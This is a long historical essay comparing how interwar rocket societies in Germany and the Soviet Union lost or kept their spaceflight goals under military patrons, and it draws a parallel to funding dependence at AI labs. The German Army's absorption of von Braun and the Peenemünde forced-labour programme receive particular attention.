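# What Happens to a Research Community's Founding Goals When a Powerful Patron Takes It Over: The Rocket Societies and the AI Labs

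## What founding goals and patrons are, and how to tell that a goal has changed

In the 1920s and early 1930s, small groups of enthusiasts in Germany, the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain set out to make spaceflight possible. They had little money, and armies soon paid for, absorbed or suppressed much of their work. Three artificial intelligence companies have a partly similar history. DeepMind (founded in London in 2010), OpenAI (San Francisco, 2015) and Anthropic (San Francisco, 2021) each began with a written aim of benefiting the public, and each came to depend on far richer backers. Both histories raise the question of what happens to a group's founding purpose once somebody else pays for the work.

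A founding goal is the purpose a group set down in its first statutes, charter, announcement or programme, before it had a dominant patron. A patron is a body whose money, facilities or permission the group cannot do without, such as an army, an owner, a large investor or a government customer. The definition includes permission because money is not always the obstacle. For example, Winter (1983) notes in *Prelude to the Space Age*, a history of the rocket societies, that an old fireworks law kept British enthusiasts from firing rockets at all. A takeover occurs when the patron replaces the group in deciding what people work on, who may know of it and who leads. This can happen through purchase, contract, hiring or decree. Accepting a patron's money is not in itself a takeover, though it often comes first.

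### The spaceflight movement

Three men worked out the theory of spaceflight more or less separately. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a deaf schoolteacher in provincial Russia, published an article in 1903 on exploring space by rocket, and proposed liquid hydrogen and liquid oxygen as propellants. Hardly anyone abroad read it. Robert Goddard, a physicist at Clark University in Massachusetts, wrote a paper for the Smithsonian Institution, dated 1919, on reaching extreme altitudes with solid-fuel rockets, and speculated near the end about hitting the Moon with a charge of flash powder. Hermann Oberth, a German-speaking professor from Transylvania, went much further in *The Rocket into Planetary Space* (1923), which described liquid-fuel rockets that could carry people and worked through space suits, food and an orbiting station. Winter considers Oberth's book the pivotal one because it turned spaceflight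 into an engineering problem that people could start working on.

Much of the publicity that followed was wrong. *Deep Impact* (Siddiqi, 2004) traces how a Smithsonian press release about Goddard's speculation grew into newspaper stories of a planned Moon shot. In October 1923 the Soviet newspaper *Izvestiia* reported Oberth's book and Goddard's supposed plan together. Tsiolkovsky, bitter at seeing foreigners get the credit, reprinted his 1903 work within weeks. By April 1924 a Moscow evening paper was giving 4 July as the launch date. When an astronomer gave a lecture in Moscow that October to explain the facts, mounted militia had to control the crowd outside. Goddard's first liquid-fuel rocket flew in 1926 and travelled no more than 60 metres.

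Societies grew out of this excitement. A Moscow group formed in 1924 and lasted about a year. The German Society for Space Travel (Verein für Raumschiffahrt, or VfR) followed in 1927. The science fiction publisher Hugo Gernsback and his magazine staff launched the American Interplanetary Society in 1930. The Soviet Group for the Study of Reaction Motion (GIRD) formed in 1931, and the British Interplanetary Society in 1933.

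The members wanted different things. From his interviews with surviving pioneers, Winter sorts them into theorists, idealists who promoted spaceflight, engineers, and a rare few who were all three. The engineers later made up the majority, and he suspects that many of them cared less about space travel than about solving a hard technical problem. Some had lost their jobs in the Depression and wanted to keep their skills up. This complicates any story of betrayal, because an engineer of that sort gives up very little when an army offers him a better workshop, even if his society's statutes list reaching the planets as a goal.

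### Why neither field could stay private

The amateurs' difficulties began with fuel. Ignoring gravity and air resistance, a rocket's final speed equals its exhaust speed multiplied by the natural logarithm of its full mass divided by its empty mass. Escaping the Earth takes about 11.2 kilometres per second. If the exhaust leaves at 2 kilometres per second, roughly what a good powder gives, the fuelled rocket must weigh about 270 times as much as the empty one. At 4 kilometres per second, which liquid hydrogen and oxygen can reach, the ratio falls to about 16. Liquid fuel therefore appealed to anyone serious about leaving the Earth.

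A liquid-fuel rocket is much more complicated than a powder rocket, which is essentially a tube. Liquid oxygen is nearly 200 degrees below zero Celsius, and the combustion chamber a few centimetres away will burn through unless it is cooled. The groups had to work out injectors, light alloys and a way to run the fuel around the chamber to cool it before burning the fuel. They also needed test stands to hold an engine down and measure its performance, and people trained to work as a team from design to launch. Even Goddard, who had only a handful of assistants, could not fund this work on a professor's salary. In 1930 the financier Daniel Guggenheim promised him $100,000 over four years, far more than a club could raise from its members.

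Goddard's search for money also explains a disagreement about his character. Winter describes him as a shy man who kept his results to himself. Siddiqi, drawing on the biographer David Clary, says he courted the press, hoping fame would bring patrons. Both may well be right, since Goddard could publicize the idea of reaching the Moon while keeping his engine drawings secret.

AI research became too expensive for private means because it needed more and more computing power. Neural networks are programs that learn from large amounts of data by adjusting a great many numerical settings. During the 2010s researchers found that larger networks, trained for longer on more data, kept giving better results. Work that a university department could once afford came to need thousands of specialised chips. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April 2023 that training GPT-4 had cost more than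 $100 million. Salaries also rose because the largest technology companies were competing for the few people with the right experience, and a lab funded by donations had to compete with them.

AI labs probably depend on patrons more than the rocket societies did. A rocket society without a patron could still fly small rockets, publish its results and recruit, but there is no cheap version of the work for a lab that aims to build the most capable systems.

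### Goal displacement, from Michels to Selznick

The classic account of how organisations drift from their purposes, the sociologist Robert Michels's 1911 study of German socialist parties and trade unions, does not involve a patron. *Organizations*, an encyclopedia survey by Blau, Perrow and colleagues, sets out his reasoning. A party needs central control and an administrative staff to win elections, and a union needs them to bargain. The leaders gain experience and victories until the members can hardly replace them. Since the radical programme seems to require a strong organisation, the leaders concentrate on protecting the organisation, and eventually they trade the radical aims for modest ones to pacify powerful opponents. Michels called this the iron law of oligarchy.

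The American sociologist Robert Merton later used the term "displacement of goals" to describe officials treating rules as ends in themselves. The term now also covers cases where another purpose, often the organisation's survival or its patron's goals, replaces the stated one, though the old words may stay in use. This wider meaning is the one that matters for the rocket societies and the labs.

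The iron law of oligarchy has exceptions. Blau and colleagues cite the International Typographical Union, an American printers' union that kept a working two-party system. Its clubs and strong local branches trained rival leaders and gave opposition a base. They also mention the Woman's Christian Temperance Union, which held to its creed after Prohibition failed and shrank as a result. So an organisation can keep its goal, though it may stop growing or even cease to exist by doing so.

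Philip Selznick brought in pressure from outside. His *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949) is about the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency set up in 1933 to control floods, produce electricity and fertiliser, and raise living standards in a poor region. Betz (1964), in *Philip Selznick*, a thesis on his theory, quotes the main passages, from which one can put the mechanism in order:

1. The agency arrived with a broad public purpose and a promise to work through the "grass roots". In practice it had to adapt to whichever local institutions were already strong enough to "smooth or block its way".
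2. It found it convenient to treat those institutions as if they were the people.
3. It brought the strongest of them, the agricultural interests with ties to the powerful Farm Bureau, into its own policy-making. Selznick called this co-optation: absorbing new elements into an organisation's leadership to avert threats to its stability or existence.
4. The newcomers used their position to win concessions. Help went to fairly well-off farmers instead of the needy ones, because the agency was buying local support for public electric power.
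5. Each concession became a commitment, a line of action that circumstances enforce, and so narrowed the next choice.

Selznick's account is useful because nobody had to announce a new purpose at any step. He also separated two kinds of co-optation. In formal co-optation, an authority gives outsiders a visible place in order to look legitimate, though real power may stay where it was. Informal co-optation means adjusting to people who already have power and letting them shape decisions. An advisory council may be formal co-optation, while a large investor whom the directors call before they vote is closer to the informal kind.

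In Selznick's Tennessee case, a rich federal agency absorbed outsiders, and its own goals changed. Everyday talk of an army "co-opting" the rocketeers reverses this, since it implies that the rocketeers' goals changed. An army that hires enthusiasts could in principle have its own plans changed too. Selznick's account is disputed, however. *Power Plays*, a later reanalysis of the agency's early history, replaces gradual adjustment with a conflict model in which "ruthless domination" is among the critical events. If that model is more accurate, apparent drift may sometimes be the result of one side winning a conflict, so it is worth checking for one.

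### Dropped, postponed, reinterpreted, or kept in words

Charles Perrow, who wrote the part on goals for Blau and colleagues, warns that almost any end can be described as a means to some larger end. His example is the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, which began with polio and later took on other diseases. If the foundation's original goal was to fight polio, its goal changed, but if it was to support research on disease, only the means changed. A follower of Michels might argue that the real goal was always to keep the executives in their jobs.

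One way out is to use the wording of the founding text to fix the level in advance, and ask what that wording would have ruled out. By that test, the foundation reinterpreted its goal by keeping the general idea of fighting disease and applying it to work the original name did not cover. Reinterpretation can be honest, and it is sometimes sensible, since founders seldom foresee much.

A goal dropped outright is easier to recognise. The Townsend organisation, an American movement for the interests of old people, replaced political action with recreation, and its members came to socialise.

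In the general hospital Perrow studied, the official statements of its goals changed slowly over the years. Its operative goals, which he inferred from the policies in force, changed a good deal more. The hospital moved from serving poor Jewish patients to serving middle-class Jews and gentiles, and from teaching towards research. Most of this change did not appear in the official statements.

Postponement is hard to distinguish from abandonment. A group that builds a weapon this year and promises a spaceship later has postponed its goal if something commits it to the later step, such as a date, a budget or a few people who keep working on it. Without such a commitment, an outsider cannot tell the two apart. Even a spaceship that eventually flies does not prove that anyone was pursuing it in the meantime. The sociologist William Bainbridge's thesis of a "military detour", which holds that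 spaceflight enthusiasts used armies to reach their own goal, depends on whether the enthusiasts were still pursuing spaceflight while they built weapons.

### Four questions for every case

The same four questions apply to the rocket groups and to the labs:

1. **What did the founding text say?** The text counts for more than later memory of it, and it can surprise. The Moscow group of April 1924 formed inside an air force academy, and its aims, which Winter reprints, included studying "the military application of rockets". The society that succeeded it in May took the military element out. An army's interest is therefore not always a departure from the founding goal.
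2. **What did the patron want, and what did it pay for?** Some funders are content for an organisation to exist and cause no complaints, which leaves it free to pursue other goals. A patron that wants a particular product by a particular date leaves much less room.
3. **What work did the group then do, and who could publish it?** Publication is a good indicator because it leaves dated evidence, and because the early societies lived by publicity. Secrecy tells of a change even where the statutes stay the same, though a group may also choose it for reasons of its own, as Goddard did.
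4. **Which safeguard existed, and what did it do when tested?** A safeguard is any arrangement meant to hold a group to its founding goal against pressure: a charter clause, a voting right, a trust, an outside enforcer, a refusal of money. Where patron and group have never wanted incompatible things, its strength is unknown. Plentiful money can hide this for years, since an organisation with a surplus can serve several goals at once and has to choose only when the surplus shrinks.

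For all three labs, evidence of what the company did has to come from contracts, votes, releases and money, because its statements are evidence only of what it said.

### Limits of the method

A handful of groups can show that an outcome is possible and how it came about, but not how often it happens. These groups are famous largely because their work produced results or a powerful patron noticed them. Winter mentions a Rocket Society founded in Savannah, Georgia, in 1918, apparently by one man, but almost nothing else is known about it. Groups that refused every patron and faded away may have left equally few records, so the cases probably understate how many groups kept their goals and achieved nothing.

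Much of the testimony on the rocket groups also dates from long after the events. Winter's pioneers explained their motives after people had walked on the Moon, when veterans of weapons work had good reason to recall spaceflight as their goal. Some stories cannot be checked. Fridrikh Tsander, the leading Soviet campaigner for spaceflight, recalled that Lenin shook his hand in 1920 and promised support. Winter can say only that the pledge seems to have been sincere and that nothing came of it. Siddiqi adds that historians long treated the work of Tsiolkovsky, Goddard and Oberth as separate national stories, a "foundation myth" that letters from Russian archives have since undercut.

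The documents about the AI labs, by contrast, are recent and plentiful, but the companies and their opponents wrote many of them while the outcome was still undecided.

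## The German spaceflight society and the German Army

### A club to build a spaceship

The German Society for Space Travel, or VfR, began as a way to pay for Hermann Oberth's rocket experiments. Max Valier, an Austrian who toured Germany lecturing on space travel, suggested the club early in 1927. He asked the science writer Willy Ley to contact Johannes Winkler, an engineer working for the church in Breslau (now Wrocław, Poland), who could handle the legal registration. About ten people founded the society in a Breslau tavern on 5 July 1927. The local court was reluctant to register it because the word for space travel did not exist in German, but gave in once the founders agreed to define the word in their statutes.

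The founders' stated purpose was that "out of small projects, large spacecraft can be developed" and sent to the stars. Their slogan was "Help create the spaceship!" Nothing in Winter's summary of the statutes concerns weapons or national defence. Most clauses dealt with dues, officers and the magazine. They also hoped careful management would bring in 200,000 marks.

For most members, belonging to the VfR mainly meant receiving its magazine, *Die Rakete*. The society claimed 500 members within a year and 870 by September 1929, and Winter says it passed 1,000 soon afterwards. *The Province of All Mankind*, a history of space in American foreign policy, says no interwar rocket society had more than 700. Winter's figures are more detailed, but the VfR may have overstated its membership, since it was eager enough for recruits to give a signed photograph of Valier to anyone who brought in three.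 Late in 1929 the VfR found that it could not afford both the magazine and experiments, and it chose experiments. According to Philip Cleator, who later founded the British society, more than 600 members left because only people near Berlin could watch a rocket fly.

Rudolf Nebel soon dominated the society. He was a former fighter pilot who had been selling kitchen gadgets when Oberth hired him to help build a rocket that would advertise Fritz Lang's film *Woman in the Moon* (1929). The rocket never flew, but the VfR inherited the equipment, and Nebel became the society's secretary. In September 1930 he talked the city of Berlin into leasing him a disused ammunition store of about 300 acres in the suburb of Reinickendorf for a nominal rent. He named it the Raketenflugplatz, or rocket airfield.

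About fifteen unemployed craftsmen lived there rent-free and ate cheap meals at a Siemens welfare kitchen. Nebel persuaded companies to give metal, petrol and tools by telling them that space travel was close. By May 1932 the group had made 87 flights and more than 270 engine tests, and its best rockets reached about 1.5 kilometres. After a rocket came down on a police building in October 1931, the police banned further flights. Three weeks later they lifted the ban but began requiring a special permit for any rocket weighing more than five kilograms with its fuel.

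### What the Army wanted from rockets

Karl Becker, an officer with a doctorate in engineering, ran the ballistics and munitions section of Army Ordnance, the department that developed weapons. He had contributed to a 1926 textbook that covered Goddard's paper and Oberth's spaceships, so he knew of their work before the VfR existed. In 1929, after Valier and the car heir Fritz von Opel drew heavy newspaper coverage with their rocket-car stunts, Becker ordered Captain von Horstig to find out what liquid-fuel rockets could do for the Army. Horstig found almost no existing work to build on. No technical university was developing liquid-fuel rockets, the VfR had not started its experiments, and some of the inventors were cranks.

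The Army wanted rockets as artillery from the beginning. Walter Dornberger, an artillery captain who joined Horstig in 1930 or 1931, remembered Becker giving him two tasks. He was first to make a solid-fuel rocket that could blanket an area five or six miles away, and then a liquid-fuel rocket that would carry more than any shell and fly farther than any gun could shoot. Becker added that secrecy was paramount.

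Many histories trace this interest to the Treaty of Versailles, which restricted German weapons after the First World War but did not mention rockets. Zak, a writer on rocket history, points out that this loophole gained the Army little, because it hid its rocket work just as it hid its illegal weapons. Petersen (2005), in *Engineering Consent*, a dissertation on the engineers who built the V-2 missile, treats the loophole as a bonus and sees the programme as part of the secret rearmament that began in 1928. The difference matters for the VfR, a public club that depended on publicity, because the Army could have paid it openly if it was relying on the loophole but could hardly work with it while rearming in secret.

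In the spring of 1930 Becker secretly made a first payment to Nebel, 5,000 marks towards launching Oberth's film rocket, but broke off contact after Nebel talked about it. Zak considers it likely that Becker was also involved in the cheap lease at Reinickendorf, which would mean the Army quietly backed the test ground from its first day.

Nebel, the VfR's most active officer, kept offering weapons to the Army, although the society's statutes were about spaceships and the Army was keeping its distance from him. In a pamphlet that Petersen dates to 1927, he proposed using rockets to bombard cities and deliver poison gas, and remarked that a mail rocket would be a good disguise for such work. In 1930 or 1931 he sent the Army a confidential memorandum on long-range artillery, which Becker did not answer. Oberth had also discussed gas warheads in his 1929 book.

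On 17 December 1930 Becker put his case to a meeting of senior Ordnance officers. Colonel Erich Karlewski, who helped decide on spending for experimental work, spoke of the invention Germany was waiting for "in order to achieve rapid liberation", and warned that another country might get there first. He approved the equivalent of $50,000 a year, and the Army granted the same amount for the following year. A year's funding was worth about 210,000 marks at the time, roughly what the VfR's founders had hoped to raise for their whole spaceship, and was twice what Guggenheim was paying Goddard each year. The $50,000 figure comes from Winter and may be too high for liquid-fuel work alone. Petersen puts the research budget at the Army's rocket station some years later at no more than 80,000 marks, which suggests that the larger sum also paid for Dornberger's solid-fuel weapons.

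Becker turned to industry before he approached the club again. In December 1931 he gave a contract to the Heylandt company, which had built engines for Valier's rocket cars until one exploded and killed Valier in 1930. Heylandt delivered an engine that produced about 20 kilograms of thrust but weighed some 180 kilograms with its tanks, so it could never have left the ground. The Army also supported individual inventors in secret, with no better results.

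### The firing at Kummersdorf

In the spring of 1932 Becker, Horstig and Dornberger visited the Raketenflugplatz in civilian clothes. Dornberger later wrote that they cared nothing for "the sixth decimal place in the calculation of a trajectory to Venus". They wanted to know how an engine's thrust changed over time, how much fuel it burned per second, which mixture was best and how to deal with the heat. The club could not tell them. Its members worked by trial and error and wrote little down, partly because they had no money for instruments and partly, it seems, because they were impatient to see a rocket fly.

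Becker nevertheless offered Nebel a fee for a demonstration at Kummersdorf, the Army's artillery range about 27 kilometres south of Berlin. The fee, which Winter gives as 1,360 marks and Zak as 1,367, was payable only if the firing succeeded. The rocket had to release a red flare at the top of its flight so that the Army's instruments could track it. Nebel did not tell the VfR's board about the offer, only the two men he needed: Klaus Riedel, the group's best designer, and Wernher von Braun, a 20-year-old student who had joined in 1930.

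The rocket took off, veered from its course and crashed before its parachute opened. Dornberger remembered a height of about 30 metres and put the event in August, while Zak gives a height of around 600 metres. The Ordnance report is dated 23 June, so Dornberger was certainly wrong about the month, and he may have been wrong about the height too.

In that report the officers conceded that Nebel's engine had worked well for "many seconds". They rejected him because he could not keep a secret and because he made claims he must have known to be untrue. By the next day someone in Ordnance had drafted a proposal for the Army's own liquid-fuel test stand, and Becker circulated it a day later. His superiors turned it down at first, but the timing suggests that what he had seen of the engine convinced him to pursue it without the club.

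Becker was still willing to support serious work if it was done in secret and on Army premises. Nebel refused, and Riedel shared his reluctance. Nebel had spent years offering the Army weapons and had hoped for a large contract, so his refusal seems not to have been a defence of the founding goal. He objected to losing control of his test ground and, probably, to losing his publicity. Von Braun went to see Becker on the group's behalf and told him that the club also relied on publicity to support itself.

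Von Braun accepted the terms that Nebel had turned down. By his own account he started work for the Army on 1 November 1932, though some sources say October. He was a doctoral student at the University of Berlin, but the Army paid him 300 marks a month and he did his research in secret at Kummersdorf. Germany was still a republic when he made this agreement, about three months before Hitler became chancellor.

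The Army needed a few people and had no use for the VfR's name, lease or statutes. It never bought the society or took a seat on its board, and as far as the sources show it paid the society nothing beyond the 5,000 marks of 1930, because the Army judged the firing a failure. After von Braun it hired Heinrich Grünow, a gifted mechanic from the Raketenflugplatz, and then Walter Riedel and Arthur Rudolph, who had worked on rocket engines at Heylandt. Klaus Riedel and several others spent the intervening years at Siemens before the Army brought them in from 1937. Selznick's idea of co-optation does not fit very well here, because the Army absorbed individuals and left the organisation outside. The VfR could have kept its founding goal unchanged and still lost the ability to pursue it.

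### How the society came apart

By then the VfR was in serious trouble for other reasons. Germany had six million unemployed at the start of 1932. Hugo Hückel, a manufacturer who had been sending 500 marks a month for experiments, stopped paying, and membership fell below 300.

Nebel's answer was the Magdeburg project. An engineer named Franz Mengering believed that humanity lives on the inside of a hollow sphere, and that a rocket fired straight up would prove it by hitting the other side. He persuaded the city of Magdeburg that the attempt would bring fame and tourists. On 27 January 1933 Nebel signed a contract to launch a rocket with a man aboard on 11 June for 25,000 marks, though he received only 3,200. He chose Kurt Heinisch, who was 21 and living on welfare, as the passenger. The large rocket was never built. A smaller one without a passenger failed several times in public, and on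 its best attempt flew almost horizontally and landed on its belly 300 metres away.

The Magdeburg work produced some useful engineering. Its engines were among the first to be cooled by running their fuel through a jacket around the combustion chamber. But Herbert Schaefer, one of the engineers, thought it would have been much more sensible to spend the same money more slowly on a small rocket. The board was appalled. Hans-Wolf von Dickhuth-Harrach, the retired major who was now president, and Ley, the vice-president, accused Nebel of falsifying the accounts and disgracing the society, and expelled him. He kept the test ground because the law supported his claim to it. The board also went to court. Ley wrote at the time that the case failed for lack of proof, but years later he said the district attorney had seen Nebel's swastika armband and been afraid to act.

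Others besides Nebel also adapted to the new regime. Petersen found that von Dickhuth-Harrach justified the expulsion in the society's newsletter by praising Hitler for making honest business respectable again. On 4 January 1934 von Dickhuth-Harrach and Ley wrote to all members, urging them to move to another society so that the ideals of the VfR would not perish. They closed with "Heil Hitler!", but Ley was already planning to leave the country, so the phrase is weak evidence of what he believed. The Raketenflugplatz lasted until that summer, when the city billed Nebel 1,600 marks for water lost through leaking taps. He could not pay, and the city cancelled the lease.

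Petersen attributes the end of the amateur rocket groups to a deliberate campaign by Becker. Once the Nazis had removed constitutional protections for private groups, the Army hired the amateurs' best people and forced nearly all the remaining groups to close by the end of 1934. It also denounced Nebel to the Gestapo, the secret police, who arrested him briefly that June. This explanation is convincing for the movement as a whole. The VfR was probably finished anyway, because its donors were gone and its leaders were in court against each other, but the Army's campaign made sure that nobody could start again.

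The ban on private rocket work was enforced, but unevenly. A court sent Friedrich Sander, a maker of rescue rockets, to prison for selling a large order to the Italian government. The Gestapo warned Albert Püllenberg, a young man building rockets out of curtain rods in Hanover, but he carried on until 1937. Dornberger had visited him around 1935 and only advised him to get an engineering degree. Püllenberg did so, and joined the Army's programme in 1939.

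The extent of press censorship is less certain. Ley claimed that the propaganda ministry had forbidden newspapers even to print the word "rocket". Winter could not find the directive, but he cites a former newspaper editor who remembered an order to submit all stories about rocket research to the censor. Krafft Ehricke, a spaceflight enthusiast who worked for the Army, said that the ban covered only military rockets. He was probably right, since he kept submitting articles on space travel to a magazine while he worked on the Army's missile. The regime seems to have allowed such articles as long as they did not discuss engines.

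### The society that refused secret money

Ley and von Dickhuth-Harrach sent their members to a society with a harmless name, the Society for Progress in Traffic Technics (EVFV). It had existed since 1920, and its stated aim was to promote transport by land, water, air and space. From February 1934 it published a magazine, *Das Neue Fahrzeug* ("The New Vehicle").

At the end of October 1934, Cleator wrote to Edward Pendray of the American Interplanetary Society that he had met Dr Steinitz, a member of the EVFV, in London two weeks earlier. Steinitz had told him that the German government had offered the society "much money" for research, on condition that the results remain unpublished and become the government's property. The society refused, understanding that the purpose was a weapon. Cleator added that someone in Germany was opening his letters, and that his correspondents had asked him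 to use plain paper and avoid the word "rocket".

This evidence is second-hand. Winter does not cite a German document confirming the offer, and Steinitz had an obvious reason to present his society well to a foreigner. But the story is probably true in outline, because the conditions are very close to those Becker had set for Nebel, and the frightened tone of the letters from Germany fits with other events at the time.

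It is much less clear that the refusal changed anything. As an organization, the EVFV stayed out of weapons work, and it published its magazine for 20 issues, until May 1937. But as far as anyone knows, it never fired a rocket. The Army lost very little because it already had von Braun, who launched two successful test rockets from the North Sea island of Borkum in December 1934. The EVFV had no test ground or team that the Army could not replace, and it could not stop its members from taking Army jobs individually. Winter suspects that some did so when the EVFV folded.

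A third group shows how well the goal of spaceflight could coexist with weapons work. Hans Kaiser, an astronomer, founded the Society for the Exploration of Space in Breslau in 1937, and it had 400 members when war broke out. It published a magazine until a paper shortage forced it to stop in 1943. Kaiser and Ehricke, another leading figure in the society, worked on the Army's missile.

### The goal inside Peenemünde

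The Army built a stand at Kummersdorf for its first rocket engines, with three concrete walls, a sliding roof and a separate room for instruments. The staff eventually grew to 78, on salaries of 2,400 to 8,000 marks a year. Secrecy now helped the engineers. In the summer of 1933 they bought Christmas sparklers to light their engines, and a year later the budget office asked why. Dornberger answered that the sparklers were for secret experiments, and the office stopped asking.

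In January 1935 an officer proposed mass-producing an enlarged version of the small rocket that had flown from Borkum. Von Braun opposed this because the rocket was inaccurate and unreliable, and because it might spoil the case for larger weapons. Petersen takes his opposition as an early sign that von Braun thought in military terms. But a man who wanted bigger rockets for any reason would naturally have argued the same way, and we can't tell from his argument which motive mattered more.

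Rockets of the size he had in mind required a new site, so in 1937 the programme moved to Peenemünde on the Baltic coast, with Dornberger in charge and von Braun as technical director. According to the historian Neufeld, von Braun was told to join the Nazi Party several months after the move. The programme's main product was the A-4, which the regime later renamed the V-2, for "vengeance weapon". It was 14 metres tall and carried a warhead of about a ton. Winter gives its range as 320 kilometres, and Petersen as nearly 240. Its top speed was roughly 1.6 kilometres per second, about a seventh of the speed needed to escape Earth's gravity.

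The first successful test came on 3 October 1942, when a rocket rose about 90 kilometres and landed some 200 kilometres away. Dornberger, who had once been bored by talk of travelling to Venus, told his staff that a new era of transport, space travel, had begun. He then said that while the war lasted their most urgent task was to perfect the rocket as a weapon, and that other uses would have to wait for peace.

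The enthusiasts still talked about spaceflight at Peenemünde. An illustrator there painted the Woman in the Moon on the side of a test rocket. Oberth, who arrived late because he needed German citizenship, wrote a paper on how to distribute weight among the stages of a multistage rocket, which is as useful for longer-range missiles as for spaceflight. But by the test for telling postponement from abandonment, the case that spaceflight was only postponed is weak. Nobody had set a date or a budget for a spaceship, and the only commitment was a general's promise about peacetime, which his government was not planning for.

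In March 1944 the Gestapo arrested von Braun. The usual account is that he had told others he cared more about spaceflight than about the weapon, and that Dornberger helped get him released. If so, the arrest is good evidence that he still held the old goal in private and that saying so had become dangerous. The SS, the Nazi organisation that ran the concentration camps, was also trying to gain control of the missile programme at the time and had its own reasons to frighten von Braun. The arrest is weaker evidence that the goal affected his work. In Air & Space's interview *How Much Did Wernher von Braun Know*, Neufeld says that von Braun went on working "day and night" for the programme even after the arrest.

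### Forced labour and the dead

Neufeld told Smithsonian Magazine that political pressure to turn the V-2 into a usable weapon grew from about 1942, because the war had begun to go badly and the regime would no longer pay for experiments alone. Germany was short of workers, and the first concentration camp prisoners arrived at Peenemünde on 17 June 1943, according to the University of Alabama in Huntsville. After British bombers hit the site in August, von Braun chaired a staff meeting on the 25th that recommended producing the missile underground with camp labour.

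The Mittelwerk factory occupied tunnels near Nordhausen in central Germany, and its workers came from the Mittelbau-Dora camp. It completed the first mass-produced missiles in January 1944, and from September 1944 to February 1945 prisoners assembled 600 to 700 a month. Rudolph was the technical head of production. Engineers reported suspected saboteurs to the SS, which implicates them in the beatings and hangings that followed.

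Petersen estimates that perhaps as many as 20,000 prisoners of the Mittelbau-Dora camps died. This is an upper figure for the whole complex, not a count of deaths on the assembly line. It includes 1,500 prisoners who died when British aircraft bombed Nordhausen in April 1945, prisoners whom the SS considered too weak to work and gassed at Auschwitz or Majdanek, and others whom guards murdered as they emptied the camp.

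*The Province of All Mankind* reports that the missile killed 2,754 people and injured 6,523 across Britain, France, Belgium and the Netherlands and among Allied troops, but these are the numbers usually reported for Britain alone. The full toll must be higher because, according to Petersen, nearly 2,200 missiles fell on London and Antwerp together. Even so, the camps that supplied the factory probably killed more people than the missile did.

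Neufeld, in *The Rocket and the Reich*, argues that the programme did not begin as a Nazi project, but that its leaders readily compromised themselves, above all over slave labour. Petersen reads him as saying that the regime decided to use prisoners and that the engineers' own planning had little to do with it. Petersen argues instead that specialists at Peenemünde actively looked for slave labour to solve their shortage of workers. The August 1943 meeting supports Petersen, because the recommendation made there came from technical staff and concerned how to build their own missile.

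The dispute over von Braun's own conduct centres on the summer of 1944. In a memorandum of 15 August he described a trip to the Buchenwald camp to choose prisoners with useful skills and arrange their transfer to Dora. Neufeld has written that von Braun's actions that summer may "implicate him directly in crimes against humanity". Ernst Stuhlinger, a longtime colleague of von Braun, rejected this, citing what he knew of von Braun's thoughts at the time. *Wernher von Braun and Concentration Camp Labor* contains their exchange. Stuhlinger's memory of von Braun's thoughts is hard to weigh against a document in von Braun's own name. Neufeld is gentler in the Air & Space interview, where he says that von Braun had "sleep-walked into a Faustian bargain" and could have done little to help the prisoners. That may be true of improving their conditions, but selecting prisoners for transfer is different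 from failing to help them.

### Why they went

Poverty explains many of the individual decisions, though not that of von Braun, whose father was a government minister in 1932. Hans Hüter, who designed most of the Magdeburg hardware, had lost his job before he came to the Raketenflugplatz, and Schaefer said that his fellow engineers needed to stay in practice. Rudolph was living on unemployment benefit of seven and a half marks a week when the Army first backed him. He had joined the Nazi Party in 1931, but he asked the party's storm troopers, a scientific foundation, several companies and finally the Army for money, and only the Army agreed.

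Petersen thinks that other historians have underrated nationalism. He quotes the society's fundraising handbills, one of which, probably from 1929, calls for a new weapon to cast off the "bonds of slavery" of Germany's payments to its former enemies, and he notes how closely such appeals match Karlewski's words about liberation. But Nebel wrote most of these appeals, and he said whatever would bring in money. He got welding wire from a Siemens director by describing space travel. He also claimed to have founded a pacifist organisation with Albert Einstein in May 1932, the month before the Kummersdorf firing, though Winter doubts that it amounted to anything. Rolf Engel, another member, recalled that the men at the test ground were evenly split between communists and Nazis and never let politics affect the work. The handbills are better evidence of what Germans would give money for than of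 what the members believed. Still, a group that advertised itself this way was already used to the idea that rockets were for the nation, and an offer from the Army would not have seemed strange.

Von Braun's ambition is hard to separate from his belief in spaceflight, because the Army offered him a doctorate, a laboratory and larger rockets all at once. He later wrote that Army money had been the only practical way to reach space. There is little reason to doubt that he wanted to build spaceships, since he had joined an unpaid club at eighteen to do it. But that wish was compatible with everything the Army asked of him up to 1945, including the trip to Buchenwald, so it did not restrain him.

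His colleague Ley left Germany in 1935 and settled in the United States, and Schaefer followed in 1936. At the time, Klaus Riedel, Hüter and Helmut Zoike were still at Siemens, waiting for the Army to have room for them. Zoike worked on gyroscopes and automatic pilots, and said afterwards that they had all regarded their work there as a continuation of their rocket work.

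## The Soviet rocket groups and the Red Army

The German Army hired a few of the VfR's members and left the society to collapse. The Soviet state absorbed whole rocket organisations, and their leaders mostly welcomed the takeover. By the end of 1931 the two main ones were a weapons laboratory in Leningrad and a group of spaceflight enthusiasts in Moscow.

### A weapons laboratory and a club in a wine cellar

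The Gas Dynamics Laboratory (GDL) existed to make weapons from the start. In May 1919, during the civil war, a chemical engineer named Nikolai Tikhomirov asked the new government to support his rocket-propelled weapons, which he hoped would help "to strengthen the Republic". According to RussianSpaceWeb's *Gas Dynamics Laboratory*, he got a laboratory in March 1921 with a staff of ten. It moved to Leningrad in 1925 and took the GDL name in 1928. That year it fired its first shell propelled by smokeless powder, which travelled about 1,300 metres. The laboratory belonged to the armed forces throughout, and in July 1931 Mikhail Tukhachevsky, the Red Army's armaments chief, took personal control of its research. By 1933 it employed 200 people.

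Even there, one spaceflight enthusiast was able to pursue his own interests. Valentin Glushko, who had written to Tsiolkovsky as a schoolboy and published an article on space stations at 18, joined the laboratory in 1929 and began work on an electric rocket engine. Its thrust was so small that it could only have been useful in space, and Winter suspects it was partly a pet project. In 1931 the laboratory's leaders moved Glushko to liquid-fuel engines for military use.

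The Moscow enthusiasts came out of the space craze of 1924. The short-lived group at the air force academy became the Society for the Study of Interplanetary Communications (OIMS), where "communications" meant travel. According to Siddiqi's *Space Enthusiasms*, its first public lecture sold out two days ahead. Nearly 180 people joined on the spot, and the evening raised 2,500 roubles. The society planned to build rockets, make films and correspond with foreigners.

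Fridrikh Tsander was its most devoted member. He had left his job at an engine factory in 1922 to design a space plane, and lived on donations from friends. The plane was to climb to about 28 kilometres on a piston engine, then switch to a rocket that would burn melted aluminium from the plane's body. Tsander greeted colleagues with "Onward to Mars!" and named his children Astra and Mercury.

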